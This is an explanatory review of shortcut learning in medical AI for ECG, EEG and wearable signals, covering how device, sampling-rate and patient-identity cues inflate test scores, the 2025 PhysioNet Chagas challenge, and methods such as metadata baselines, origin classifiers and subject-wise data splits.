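# Shortcut learning and external validation failures in AI for ECG, EEG and wearable signals

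## How a model can learn the recording instead of the body

Some machine-learning models that diagnose patients from physiological signals score very well on data from the hospital where they were developed but much worse on data from other hospitals. One reason is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on some feature of the recording process, such as the brand of machine, that correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but does not elsewhere.

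Three signals come up most often. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds in 12 channels called leads. Each normal beat shows a small bump as the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a tall spike as the lower chambers activate (the QRS complex) and a slower wave as the lower chambers recover (the T wave). An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually from the scalp, where the voltages are millionths of a volt. Doctors use it to look for seizures and stage sleep, among other things. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) measures the pulse with light. A sensor, often in a smartwatch, shines light into the skin and records how much comes back as the blood volume changes. A PPG can show an irregular pulse but contains no P wave.

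A classifier takes a stretch of signal and returns a number for each diagnosis, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the diagnosis is more likely. A threshold turns the number into a yes or a no. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the model ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than the reverse.

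In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce its errors on recordings with known diagnoses. This procedure doesn't specify which property of the signal the model should use. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) gives the example of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that cardiologists recognise by missing P waves and irregular gaps between beats. If the heart happens to beat about 88 times a minute in many of the training examples, the model may learn to detect that rate instead, and it will then miss atrial fibrillation in a faster or slower heart. The heart rate is the model's spurious objective, meaning what it in effect learned to detect, where that differs from what its makers wanted.

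### Where the idea comes from

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped a scattered set of such failures under one name. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. In their toy example, a small network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. In an earlier, well-known medical case, a pneumonia detector recognised which hospital a chest X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new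 hospitals.

The stars and moons also show why an ordinary test misses the problem. A model can sort the training pictures correctly by shape, position or number of white pixels (moons are smaller). Each rule also works on test pictures from the same pool, so a high test score doesn't show whether the model learned the intended rule or one of the other two.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a later survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, in which a feature irrelevant to the task is correlated with the label. It becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Atrial fibrillation is more common in old people everywhere, but it is correlated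 with a particular machine only because of which patients that machine recorded. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. Age is a fair input for predicting future risk, but a poor substitute for the rhythm when a model is meant to detect what the heart is doing now.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls such features spurious because their link with the label tends to shift in real-world data. An earlier version required spurious features to be non-predictive. Steinmann and colleagues objected that a correlation can be perfect in a dataset and still be spurious. This matters for physiological signals, where a pooled dataset may contain one source with only ill people and another with only healthy ones.

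A compact formal version appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), from research on choosing algorithms automatically. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data,

P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core),

so the spurious part adds information that the core part lacks. In use the two sides are equal and it adds nothing. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

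### How the recording gets into the signal

The provenance of a recording is how it was made and later processed, including the device, site, date, settings and electrode reference. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, points out that the device, sampling frequency, channels and preprocessing define a physiological signal along with the physiology. Traces of provenance enter the signal at every stage between the skin and the data file.

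A chest electrode placed one rib too high changes the wave shapes in its lead, and if a ward's staff routinely place it there, the change will appear in every patient's recording. Loose contact, movement and breathing add baseline wander, a slow drift of the whole trace. *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification* attributes the particular artifacts of wearable EEG to dry electrodes and free movement, and reports that reduced scalp coverage makes them harder to manage. According to *From Biosignals to Bedside*, such variability can dominate the physiological signal in wearable recordings generally.

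An EEG waveform also depends on the reference voltage, because every channel is a difference between two voltages. A laboratory that measures each electrode against the ear lobe gets a different waveform from the same brain than one that measures against the average of all electrodes. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) note in *PhysioTRACE* that the choice of reference and montage (the scheme for pairing electrodes) is enough to change amplitudes, scalp maps and frequency estimates.

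The mains supply in a building adds hum to the recording. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* lists this hum among the most common kinds of ECG noise, at 50 or 60 Hz depending on the country. A machine can filter it out, but a narrow filter leaves a gap in the spectrum at the same frequency, and a model can identify the country from the gap about as well as from the hum. Other filters, which suppress slow drift or muscle noise, differ between makers and between settings. Many ECG machines also produce a calibration pulse, a small rectangular step of known voltage, and some exported files include it at one end of the trace. A firmware update can change any of this. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of an imaging method that combines light and sound, warns that the same device can acquire a new fingerprint through sensor wear,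 a software update or maintenance.

The sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, is the easiest of these marks to overlook because it seems to be just a file property. *CardioRAG* (2025) describes a model for detecting Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America that can damage the heart. Its confirmed cases come from SaMi-Trop, a Brazilian set of 1,631 ECGs recorded at 400 Hz, and its negative controls come from PTB-XL, a German set of 21,799 ECGs at 500 Hz. In these two sets alone, the sampling rate perfectly separates cases from controls. *CardioRAG* also uses a third set, CODE-15%, which has more than 300,000 Brazilian ECGs at 400 Hz with both positive and negative labels. Adding it makes the cue much weaker because most 400 Hz recordings are then negative, but all 500 Hz recordings are still negative too.

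Resampling recordings to a common rate does not erase the effects of their original rates. A signal sampled at 100 Hz cannot contain frequencies above 50 Hz, so converting it to 500 Hz leaves its spectrum empty above 50 Hz. The three ECG collections in *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification* show how much processing can precede a common format. One came at 100 Hz after earlier resampling and another at 500 Hz. The third consisted of 576 ten-second segments that the researchers had cut from 48 long two-lead recordings made at 360 Hz. Cropping and padding also leave traces, such as where in the recording a segment begins or the zeros that software adds when a recording is too short.

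### The person, the date and the choice of cases

Some cues would remain even if every hospital used the same machine with the same settings.

People's heartbeats differ enough to identify them. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) dates ECG recognition to 2001 and gives accuracies between 75 and 100%, depending on the device, the length of the recording and the interval between recordings. Recognition does not require different makes of machine. *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (2026) drew its training data from an archive of 1.1 million ECGs, all recorded on one model of electrocardiograph over 15 years. If a person has recordings in both the training and the test data, a model can recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis from training, which it cannot do for a new patient. This is a form of data leakage, in which training or testing includes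 information that would not be available in real use and that inflates the measured performance.

If researchers record ill and healthy people at different times, a model can use signs of the recording date as a cue to the diagnosis. The photoacoustic study specifically warns that if patients enrol first and controls later, every change in the device between the two periods is correlated with the diagnosis. Staff, electrodes and export software also change over the same months.

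The way cases entered the dataset can also give a model a shortcut. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) describes the data sources for an open competition on this task. Everyone in SaMi-Trop had Chagas disease confirmed by blood test and already had heart damage from it. In CODE-15%, about 2% of patients reported having the disease. Besides the sampling rate, a model can therefore tell SaMi-Trop from PTB-XL by differences between Brazil and Germany, or between patients with heart damage and a general collection. Some of what separates the two datasets is real heart disease, but not necessarily Chagas disease.

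Less extreme selection has similar but milder effects. Hospitals differ widely in case mix, which is the make-up of a patient group by age, sex, illness and severity. In the ECG collections in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, the mean age was 64 at a Boston hospital and 54 at a Shanghai hospital. Five-year mortality in the Boston group was 35%. When such collections are pooled, any feature of a recording that reveals its source also gives some information about the patient's risk of death.

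### Three conditions for harm

A cue of this kind can do harm only if three things hold:

- The model can read the cue from the signal.
- The cue goes with the label in the training data.
- The link between cue and label changes where people use the model.

A cue from the recording device reduces a model's accuracy only if three conditions hold. The device must leave a trace in the signal, it must have recorded ill and healthy people in unequal shares, and the link between device and illness must later change. Few people can guarantee that the link will stay stable, because a hospital may replace its machines.

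Decodability is the ability to predict provenance from the signal or from a model's internal representation of it. It is often high. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff found, in *70,075 12-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank*, that a network can identify which study an ECG comes from. High decodability does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. Mussabayeva and colleagues distinguish what a model's representation contains from what its decisions depend on, since a classifier can ignore information that is easy to extract. Reliance, the degree to which decisions change when only the shortcut or its link with the label changes, needs a separate test.

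The last condition is the reason for external validation, which means testing a finished model on people and recordings from a source not used to build it. Gerlt and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic model that finds signs of past or future atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking ECG. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the clinic's own patients but lower in outside evaluations, near 0.62 in one population study. Such a drop alone does not show that the model learned a shortcut, because a different case mix, with milder disease that is harder to detect, can also lower the AUROC.

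### An example with two devices

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 recordings. Device A recorded 400 healthy and 100 ill people, perhaps at a check-up clinic. Device B recorded 150 healthy and 350 ill people on a cardiology ward. A model labels every recording from device B "ill" and uses no information about the heart.

The rule is right about the 400 healthy people on A and the 350 ill people on B, or 75% of the 1,000 people. Always answering "healthy" would be right for 55%. The rule gives the higher score to 350 of the 450 ill people (78%) and the lower score to 400 of the 550 healthy people (73%). When a score takes only two values, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, here about 0.75. Testing on a random fifth of the data would not expose the rule. That fifth would have about 80 healthy and 20 ill people on A and 30 healthy and 70 ill people on B, so accuracy would again be about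 75%.

The table shows the same rule applied to three groups of 1,000 people. Each group has 550 healthy and 450 ill members, and each device records 500 of them. The groups differ only in how device and illness are linked.

| Link between device and illness | Device A: healthy / ill | Device B: healthy / ill | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 400 / 100 | 150 / 350 | 75% | 0.75 |
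| Absent | 275 / 225 | 275 / 225 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 150 / 350 | 400 / 100 | 25% | 0.25 |

If the link between device and illness reverses, the rule does worse than guessing. This case falls outside the strict definition above, in which the cue carries no information once the model is in use. It can easily happen if the ward and the clinic swap machines. It is more likely that a new clinic buys only device B. The rule then labels every patient ill, and if only 5% are ill, it is wrong about the other 95%.

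### Why a hard target invites shortcuts

Real models seldom ignore the body completely. They combine evidence from the body with evidence from the recording device. One person in five recorded on device A is ill, so the odds of illness are 1 to 4. On device B the odds are 7 to 3. Even a model that weighed all the evidence correctly for the training data would therefore give the same heartbeat about nine times the odds of illness if it came from B instead of A. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds on this view of a shortcut as a large difference in disease prevalence between groups.

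The factor of nine matters less when the heartbeat itself is strong evidence of illness. If the waveform multiplies the odds of illness by a thousand, the model's probability is above 99% on either device. If the waveform only doubles the odds, the probability is 33% on device A and 82% on device B, so the diagnosis depends on which device was used.

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found this pattern in real ECGs. They compared an easy target, sex, with a hard one, diabetes, and distributed each either evenly or unevenly across the pooled studies. Bias appeared only when the target was both hard to predict and unevenly distributed.

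Neural networks can also rely on a feature more than its predictive value justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. They built artificial data with two features. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. In images, enlarging the shortcut object had a similar effect. ECGs plausibly have the same imbalance, since a filter acts on every sample of every lead, while an early sign of disease may alter only a few milliseconds of the beat.

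An easy spurious cue also delays the learning of the real one. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), models learned the real features more slowly when the spurious features were simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. On datasets of limited size, this delay was associated with poorer overall performance.

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks on artificial data points, varying the difficulty of the task and the share of examples in which the misleading association held. On easy tasks, the networks began to rely on the spurious feature only when that share reached about 99%. A network of fixed size relied on it more as the true rule grew more complicated. Larger networks relied on it less than smaller ones, but this reversed when the classes overlapped and the true features could not determine the class in every case. Larger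 networks were then more prone to the shortcut, especially when few examples broke the association. Detecting diabetes from an ECG is probably closer to the overlapping case, which is a reason not to expect a larger network to solve the problem by itself.

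## Checking whether the data give away the answer

A cue from the recording can do harm only if it goes with the diagnosis in the training data. Researchers can look for such a link before they train any diagnostic model. The check has four steps:

1. Tabulate the label against device, site, date, software version and source dataset.
2. Try to predict the label from those facts alone.
3. Train a network to identify the source of each signal.
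4. Decide whether the link between source and label is strong enough to matter.

Making the table takes the least work and is sometimes enough on its own. Identifying the source from the signal takes more work, but it can detect traces of the recording process that nobody wrote down.

### Tabulating the label against provenance

The table has a row for each source, device, site or period, and gives the number of recordings and the share with the diagnosis. The 2025 PhysioNet Challenge offers a well-documented example. PhysioNet is a public archive of physiological recordings with a yearly open competition. In 2025 the organisers asked teams to detect Chagas disease from 12-lead ECGs, and 111 teams sent in entries. They supplied three training datasets, which *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* describes as follows:

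| Source | Country and years | Sampling rate | Recordings | With Chagas disease | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | Brazil, 2010–2016 | 400 Hz | 335,621 | 1.92% | Patients' own reports |
| SaMi-Trop | Brazil, 2011–2012 | 400 Hz | 1,631 | 100% | Blood test |
| PTB-XL | Germany, 1989–1996 | 500 Hz | 21,779 | 0% | Assumed from location |

Two of the three sources each contain only one label. The German recordings also end 14 years before the Brazilian ones begin, so any change in ECG machines over that time separates PTB-XL from every Chagas case. Label quality also varies by source. Nobody tested the German patients for Chagas disease, and the organisers assumed they didn't have it because it isn't endemic in Europe.

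The same figures can be used to estimate how well a model could do by knowing only the source of each recording. A rule that ranks every SaMi-Trop recording highest, then CODE-15%, then PTB-XL, has a modest AUROC of about 0.63 on the training data. However, the Challenge scored models by the share of all Chagas cases that fall within the 5% of recordings ranked highest, which is roughly the proportion of patients Brazil can give a blood test. On this measure, the source rule scores about 0.24, compared with 0.05 for random ranking, because SaMi-Trop holds a fifth of all positive recordings and all of them fit into the top 5%. Researchers should therefore score the source rule in the same way as the diagnostic model.

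They also need to redo the table whenever they exclude data. In *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) left out CODE-15% because its labels are self-reported by patients. This made the labels more reliable, but all positive recordings now came from SaMi-Trop and all negative ones from PTB-XL, so the source alone predicted the label perfectly. Dong and colleagues named this coupling as a primary confounder. In their early experiments, a model trained only to classify recordings as Chagas or no Chagas quickly overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training data, even though they had given all the recordings the same filter, sampling rate and length.

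The table should also include recording length. According to *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, most recordings in the two Brazilian sets last either 7.3 or 10.2 seconds, while those in PTB-XL last 10. In *Evaluating Auxiliary Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Across Heterogeneous Datasets*, Singstad, Eidheim and colleagues cut every recording to 7 seconds rather than pad the short ones with zeros, which they reasoned might teach a model to label any padded ECG as Chagas.

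### Predicting the label from the metadata

A table covering dozens of machines and several software versions has too many cells to read, and the diagnosis may be linked only to certain combinations of machine and version. To handle both problems, researchers use a metadata-only baseline, an ordinary classifier that receives each recording's provenance but none of its signal. They use the same training and test patients as for the diagnostic model.

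Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, tested whether facts about the ECG machine alone could predict heart attack diagnoses. Their data came from 44,370 emergency visits for chest pain at eight hospitals in Skåne, Sweden. They first trained networks to predict from the ECG whether the patient would be diagnosed with a heart attack within 30 days, which happened after about 6% of visits. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.85. They then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on facts about the machine, including its brand, software version, location and the number of its cart. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

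The test data contained 12,743 visits and about 740 heart attacks, enough to make this result meaningful. With those numbers, chance moves the AUROC of a useless model by about 0.02 in either direction, so a baseline with a true AUROC of 0.55 would have been clearly distinguishable from a useless one.

The metadata were probably so uninformative because of how patients entered the dataset. Everyone came to an emergency department with the same complaint within the same two years, and the ECG usually dates from the first hours of the visit. No hospital supplied only heart attack patients or only healthy people, whereas in the Chagas disease data, SaMi-Trop supplied only people with the disease and PTB-XL only people without it.

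Nyström and colleagues wrote that the result dispelled their worries about shortcuts from the ECG machines. This is reasonable for the facts they included, because recognising a machine doesn't help a network predict an outcome unrelated to that machine. Unrecorded differences could still create a shortcut. For example, the researchers accepted ECGs that paramedics had taken before arrival, and people who come by ambulance may be sicker. The baseline could detect this link only if the brand, location or cart number distinguished ambulance machines from hospital machines.

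Metadata can also enter the diagnostic model by accident. In the Chagas competition, the text file that accompanied each ECG listed the name of the source dataset after age, sex and the Chagas label. A team that fed every available field into its model would have given it the source. In June 2025 the organisers warned teams about such cues in a forum post, *(Mis)using features that are noncasually correlated with the Challenge labels* (PhysioNet Challenge, 2025). In the first phase of the competition, they had noticed that many algorithms trained on dataset names and sampling rates. They also mentioned a less obvious cue, the signal power around 50 and 60 Hz, where mains hum appears.

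In *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas*, Dupont and Povinelli tested the mains cue by itself by giving a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, a single feature based on these frequencies. The classifier separated recordings with and without Chagas disease better than chance, and more sophisticated models also learned the cue. This kind of baseline is useful when the metadata are missing because it requires only the signals.

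They then searched for other suspicious features by comparing positive cases from SaMi-Trop with positive cases from CODE-15%, and negative cases from PTB-XL with negative cases from CODE-15%. For each feature they trained a small decision tree and discarded the feature if the tree's errors had a different distribution in the two datasets. Comparing cases with the same label is sensible, but patients with the same label can still differ in their disease. Everyone in SaMi-Trop had heart damage, whereas many people who report Chagas disease in CODE-15% may have none. The test could therefore discard a feature that measures heart damage as well as one that measures mains hum. The two entries that Dupont and Povinelli describe scored only 0.091 and 0.150 in the competition, so removing suspicious features did not by itself produce a good detector.

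### Identifying the source from the signal

An origin classifier is a network that predicts a signal's source from the signal alone. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained one on 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests the network on each fifth of the data after training it on the rest. The network assigned 93.4% of the ECGs to the right cohort, but its F1 score was only 77.1%.

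The two figures differ because the cohorts differ in size. Accuracy counts every ECG once, so it mostly reflects the largest cohorts. F1 combines precision, the share of ECGs assigned to a cohort that really belong to it, with recall, the share of the cohort's ECGs that the network finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Researchers can calculate F1 for each cohort and take the average, which gives a small cohort as much weight as a large one. For example, if a network correctly assigns 890 of 900 ECGs from one cohort and 50 of 100 from another, its accuracy is 94%. Its F1 is 0.97 for the large cohort but 0.63 for the small one, and the average is 0.80. A network that always named the large cohort would reach 90% accuracy but an average F1 of 0.47. The similar gap in the Danish and British data suggests that the network did worse on the smaller cohorts. Researchers who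 report the accuracy of an origin classifier should also report the largest source's share of the data, which is the accuracy of always guessing that source.

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not explain how the network told the cohorts apart, even after considering the ECG device, its software and differences between the populations in age, sex and other illnesses. Researchers who pool such data therefore can't assume that using the same device and software everywhere will remove the cue.

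A metadata-only baseline should include the cohort name as an input, because the name represents every constant difference between cohorts, including unidentified ones. The baseline will then detect any link between those differences and the label. It will not detect a link between the label and something that changed within a cohort, such as a filter setting that a technician altered without recording it.

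An origin classifier can also succeed simply because the sources contain different patients. To address this, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues matched patients for age and sex in *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models* (2023). They took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 with a normal rhythm from each of three public datasets of ten-second ECGs at 500 Hz: PTB-XL, a set from Chapman University and a set from the US state of Georgia. They also divided each ECG by its largest value so that differences in scale could not identify the source. An algorithm that received neither the diagnoses nor the source names then placed similar ECGs close together on a two-dimensional map. The ECGs still separated partly by source as well as by rhythm.

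Plagwitz and colleagues also trained networks on each dataset in turn and tested them on the other two. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right, was about 0.04 lower on the unfamiliar datasets for atrial fibrillation and 0.08 lower for sex. Doctors may also have labelled the ECGs differently across datasets, which could explain part of the drop for atrial fibrillation but hardly the drop for sex.

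Another precaution is to give the origin classifier only recordings with the same label. Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, trained a network to distinguish CODE-15% from PTB-XL using only people without Chagas disease. PTB-XL has no Chagas cases, so if they had included positive cases, the network could have ruled out PTB-XL by recognising the disease. The test recordings must also come from people who are not in the training data, because a network can recognise individuals.

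Where pooled cohorts may confound a diagnostic model, Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend training a model to separate the cohorts, as a baseline for the strength of the confounding. One simple way to express that strength is to turn the origin classifier into a diagnostic model. For each signal, multiply the probability of each source by the share of ill people in that source, and add up the results:

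score(signal) = Σ P(source | signal) × P(ill | source).

In the earlier example with two devices, 20% of the people recorded on device A were ill and 70% of those on device B. If the origin classifier gives a recording a 90% probability of coming from B, its score is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The AUROC of these scores estimates how well a model could do on the same data by recognising the device alone. With a perfect origin classifier, it would be 0.75. A diagnostic model's AUROC of 0.77 on those data would be weak evidence that the model had detected the disease, although this comparison can't prove that it relies on the device.

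### Deciding whether the link is strong enough to matter

If the source predicts the label no better than chance, as in the Swedish heart attack data, researchers can go on to train the diagnostic model. If it predicts the label well, the difficulty of the target also matters, as Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found with sex and diabetes. When a target is hard to predict and unevenly distributed across sources, researchers have reason to change the data before training, or at least to distrust a good score on them.

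A dataset in which each source has only one label is the worst case, because nothing in it distinguishes the marks of the source from the signs of the disease. The entries of Singstad and colleagues in the Chagas competition show what can follow. The organisers scored them on hidden data from other sources, where random ranking would give 0.05:

| Source of positive cases | Source of negative cases | Pretraining | Score on hidden data |
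|---|---|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop | PTB-XL | On CODE-15% | 0.040 |
| SaMi-Trop | PTB-XL | None | 0.066 |
| CODE-15% | CODE-15% | None | 0.143 |
| SaMi-Trop and CODE-15% | CODE-15% | None | 0.316 |

During pretraining, the network learned to predict age, sex and several ECG abnormalities. Singstad and colleagues considered whether this had taught it the wrong features for Chagas disease, but thought it more plausible that the network had learned to tell the two datasets apart. The poor result without pretraining supports their explanation.

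The best combination also includes SaMi-Trop, in which every case is positive, so including a source with only one label doesn't always ruin a model. It probably helped that CODE-15% contains both labels and resembles SaMi-Trop in country, sampling rate and recording length, which makes recognising the dataset less useful for predicting the label. However, CODE-15% is also about 15 times the size of PTB-XL, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of similarity.

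### How organisers and teams handled the Chagas data

The organisers declined some teams' request to resample the training data to a common rate. They wrote in their PhysioNet Challenge post that resampling would not disguise the differences between the datasets, and that they wanted to see how teams would approach the problem. They focused instead on the hidden data, which came from three Brazilian sources that had never been public (REDS-II, SaMi-Trop 3 and ELSA-Brasil). Each source contained positive and negative cases with blood tests, and none was sampled at 400 Hz, the rate of the Brazilian training sets. A model that had learned to recognise SaMi-Trop or PTB-XL would therefore gain little from that ability on the new sources.

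REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 contained many positive cases by design. To bring the share of positives down to a realistic 2%, the organisers added many slightly altered copies of the negative recordings, varying the noise, sampling rate and filters to imitate different ECG machines. They altered the positive recordings in the same ways, because otherwise the alterations would have marked a recording as negative. They also built a classifier to identify the source database and tested it on their own hidden data, to make sure that teams could not exploit such cues.

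Copying the negative recordings enlarged the REDS-II validation set from 1,419 recordings to 37,779, so each negative recording appears in roughly 58 versions. The enlarged set has a realistic prevalence but contains much less independent information than 37,779 separate recordings would.

In *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer–based ECG Foundation Model*, the winning team of Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the known cues useless. During training, they added artificial mains hum, at either 50 or 60 Hz, to a random half of the examples. They also cropped every ECG to a random length, shifted it in time and filled the gaps with zeros. Hum and zeros then appeared in recordings from every source. The model scored 0.490 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.445 on the hidden validation set. This small gap suggests that the model did not rely heavily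 on which training set a recording came from.

Van Santvliet and colleagues' score rose by 0.05 on the hidden validation set between their first and last entries, but by only about 0.027 on the training data. They suggest that hidden confounders may explain the difference, because a cue that raises the training score masks the benefit of removing it. But they changed several things between the two entries, so the improvement can't be credited to the artificial hum alone.

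Haidamous and colleagues had a much larger gap between their cross-validation and hidden test scores. They trained their diagnostic model adversarially, using their dataset classifier to penalise features that revealed the source. The model scored 0.585 in cross-validation, 0.350 on the hidden validation set and 0.144 on the hidden test set, which placed them 35th of 40 teams. They attributed the drop to the large pretrained network on which they had built the model, whose weights they had kept fixed.

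The label-by-provenance table suggests another possible reason. The team ignored the self-reported labels in CODE-15%, so all their labelled positive cases came from SaMi-Trop. Their dataset classifier distinguished only CODE-15% from PTB-XL, so it did not penalise the model for recognising SaMi-Trop, which was the most useful cue.

Dong and colleagues also trained against a dataset classifier, but theirs covered the two sources they used. To keep this training from suppressing signs of disease along with signs of the source, they divided each dataset into normal and abnormal ECGs and trained the model on the four resulting groups. They scored 0.173 on the hidden test set and came 31st of 41. They concluded that some confounding remained after training, and that they had too few Chagas patients with normal ECGs to separate the disease from heart abnormalities in general.

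Across all teams, scores fell from one hidden source to the next, as the figures from *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* show:

| Hidden data | Median score | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation | 0.279 | 0.445 |
| REDS-II, test | 0.275 | 0.468 |
| SaMi-Trop 3, test | 0.236 | 0.376 |
| ELSA-Brasil, test | 0.100 | 0.125 |

ELSA-Brasil comes closest to a national screening programme, and even the winning model found only 12.5% of the Chagas cases there within the top 5%, two and a half times as many as random testing would find. Shortcuts may not be the main reason for the drop in performance. More of the people in ELSA-Brasil had no symptoms, and an infection that hasn't yet affected the heart may leave little for any model to detect. The ECG machines and collection practices also differed, and the competition could not separate these causes.

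### A dataset audit with wearable sensors

A diagnosis can also coincide with things other than where the data came from. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, examined a public dataset of 1,356 walking trials and reported an imbalance in which side of the body was affected. The participants wore motion sensors on the head, the lower back and both feet. A network processed each sensor's signals separately, then combined the four results in a weighted sum. It calculated these attention weights from the signals, and they always added up to 100%. A sensor with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the diagnosis.

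When distinguishing people with hip osteoarthritis from healthy people, the network gave 71.0% of the weight to the right foot and 0.1% to the left. For stroke, the figures were 77.4% and 0.0%. This was strange because both conditions can affect either side and doctors compare the two legs. The AUROC was high for both osteoarthritis (0.990) and stroke (0.950), so the ordinary test did not reveal a problem.

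Sadeghsalehi then went back to the paper that describes the dataset. By this account, all 15 patients with osteoarthritis in one hip had it on the right, and the paper lists 47 stroke patients under "right" and two under "left". If so, the network would have learned to detect an abnormal right foot and might miss a patient with a bad left hip.

The weights are good evidence about which sensors this network used, but the explanation is much less certain. The stroke figures include a third category, "ambidextrous", which makes sense for handedness but not for the side of a paralysis. If the figures describe handedness, they don't show which leg was weak. The network also gave the right foot more weight than the left for Parkinson's disease (52.5% versus 11.2%), and Sadeghsalehi reports no imbalance between sides for that group. When the task was to distinguish Parkinson's disease from stroke,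 the left foot received 46.8% and the right foot 1.5%. If nearly every stroke patient had a weak right leg, the right foot should have been especially useful for that task.

The test sets were also small. The osteoarthritis test had two positive and 12 negative cases, and the stroke test had eight positive and 11 negative. The four groups of participants add up to 307 people, but the whole dataset has 260.

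Sadeghsalehi averaged the attention weights over all test recordings to make them more stable, and the confidence intervals for the averages were narrow. Those intervals cover variation between recordings but not between networks. Both feet provide much of the same information during walking, so a second network with different random starting weights might have given more weight to the left foot. Training the network several times would show whether the preference is stable. A table of diagnosis against affected side, made from the patients' records, would test the explanation directly without a network.

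## Splitting the data by person, session and time

Even when a dataset comes from one hospital and one machine, a model's test score can be misleading if researchers put recordings from the same people in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising those people.

### How shuffled segments give away the person

Few EEG datasets include more than a hundred people. To get enough examples, researchers usually cut each recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. A segment-wise split assigns segments to the training and test sets at random, so nearly everyone has segments in both. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's segments in the same set.

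Suppose 20 ill and 20 healthy people supply 100 segments each, and a random fifth of the 4,000 segments becomes the test set. Each person then has about 80 segments in the training data and 20 in the test data. This split allows identity confounding, in which a model recognizes the person a segment came from and repeats that person's diagnosis from the training data. If it matches every segment to the right person, it will classify all 800 test segments correctly without having learned anything about the disease.

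Less reliable recognition also works. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, cite an experiment in which an ordinary network picked the right person out of 40 for up to 62.6% of the EEG examples, where guessing would give 2.5%. Suppose the model in the example does equally well and otherwise picks one of the other 39 people at random. Of those 39, 19 have the same diagnosis as the right person, so some of its mistakes do no harm. Its accuracy for the diagnosis is

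0.626 + 0.374 × 19/39 ≈ 0.81.

Suppose the researchers instead set aside all the segments from four ill and four healthy people. The model can only give each new person the diagnosis of whoever looks most similar in the training data. That is no better than chance, so the expected accuracy falls to 50%.

The 800 test segments also measure accuracy much less precisely than 800 independent segments would. If all 100 segments from a new person resemble the same training person, the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The test then has only eight independent results, and a useless model with an even chance of being right about each person will get at least six of the eight right about one time in seven.

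### Choosing what to hold out

The right split depends on what the model is for:

| Use of the model | Training data | Test data | What shuffled segments would give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing new people | Some people | Other people | Who the person is |
| Detecting seizures or other passing states in a known person | Earlier sessions, blocks or seizures | Later ones from the same person | Which session, block or seizure it is |
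| Predicting how a known patient's illness will develop | Everything up to a certain date | Everything after it | How the illness turned out |

A model that has to work in new hospitals also needs a test on whole hospitals that supplied no training data.

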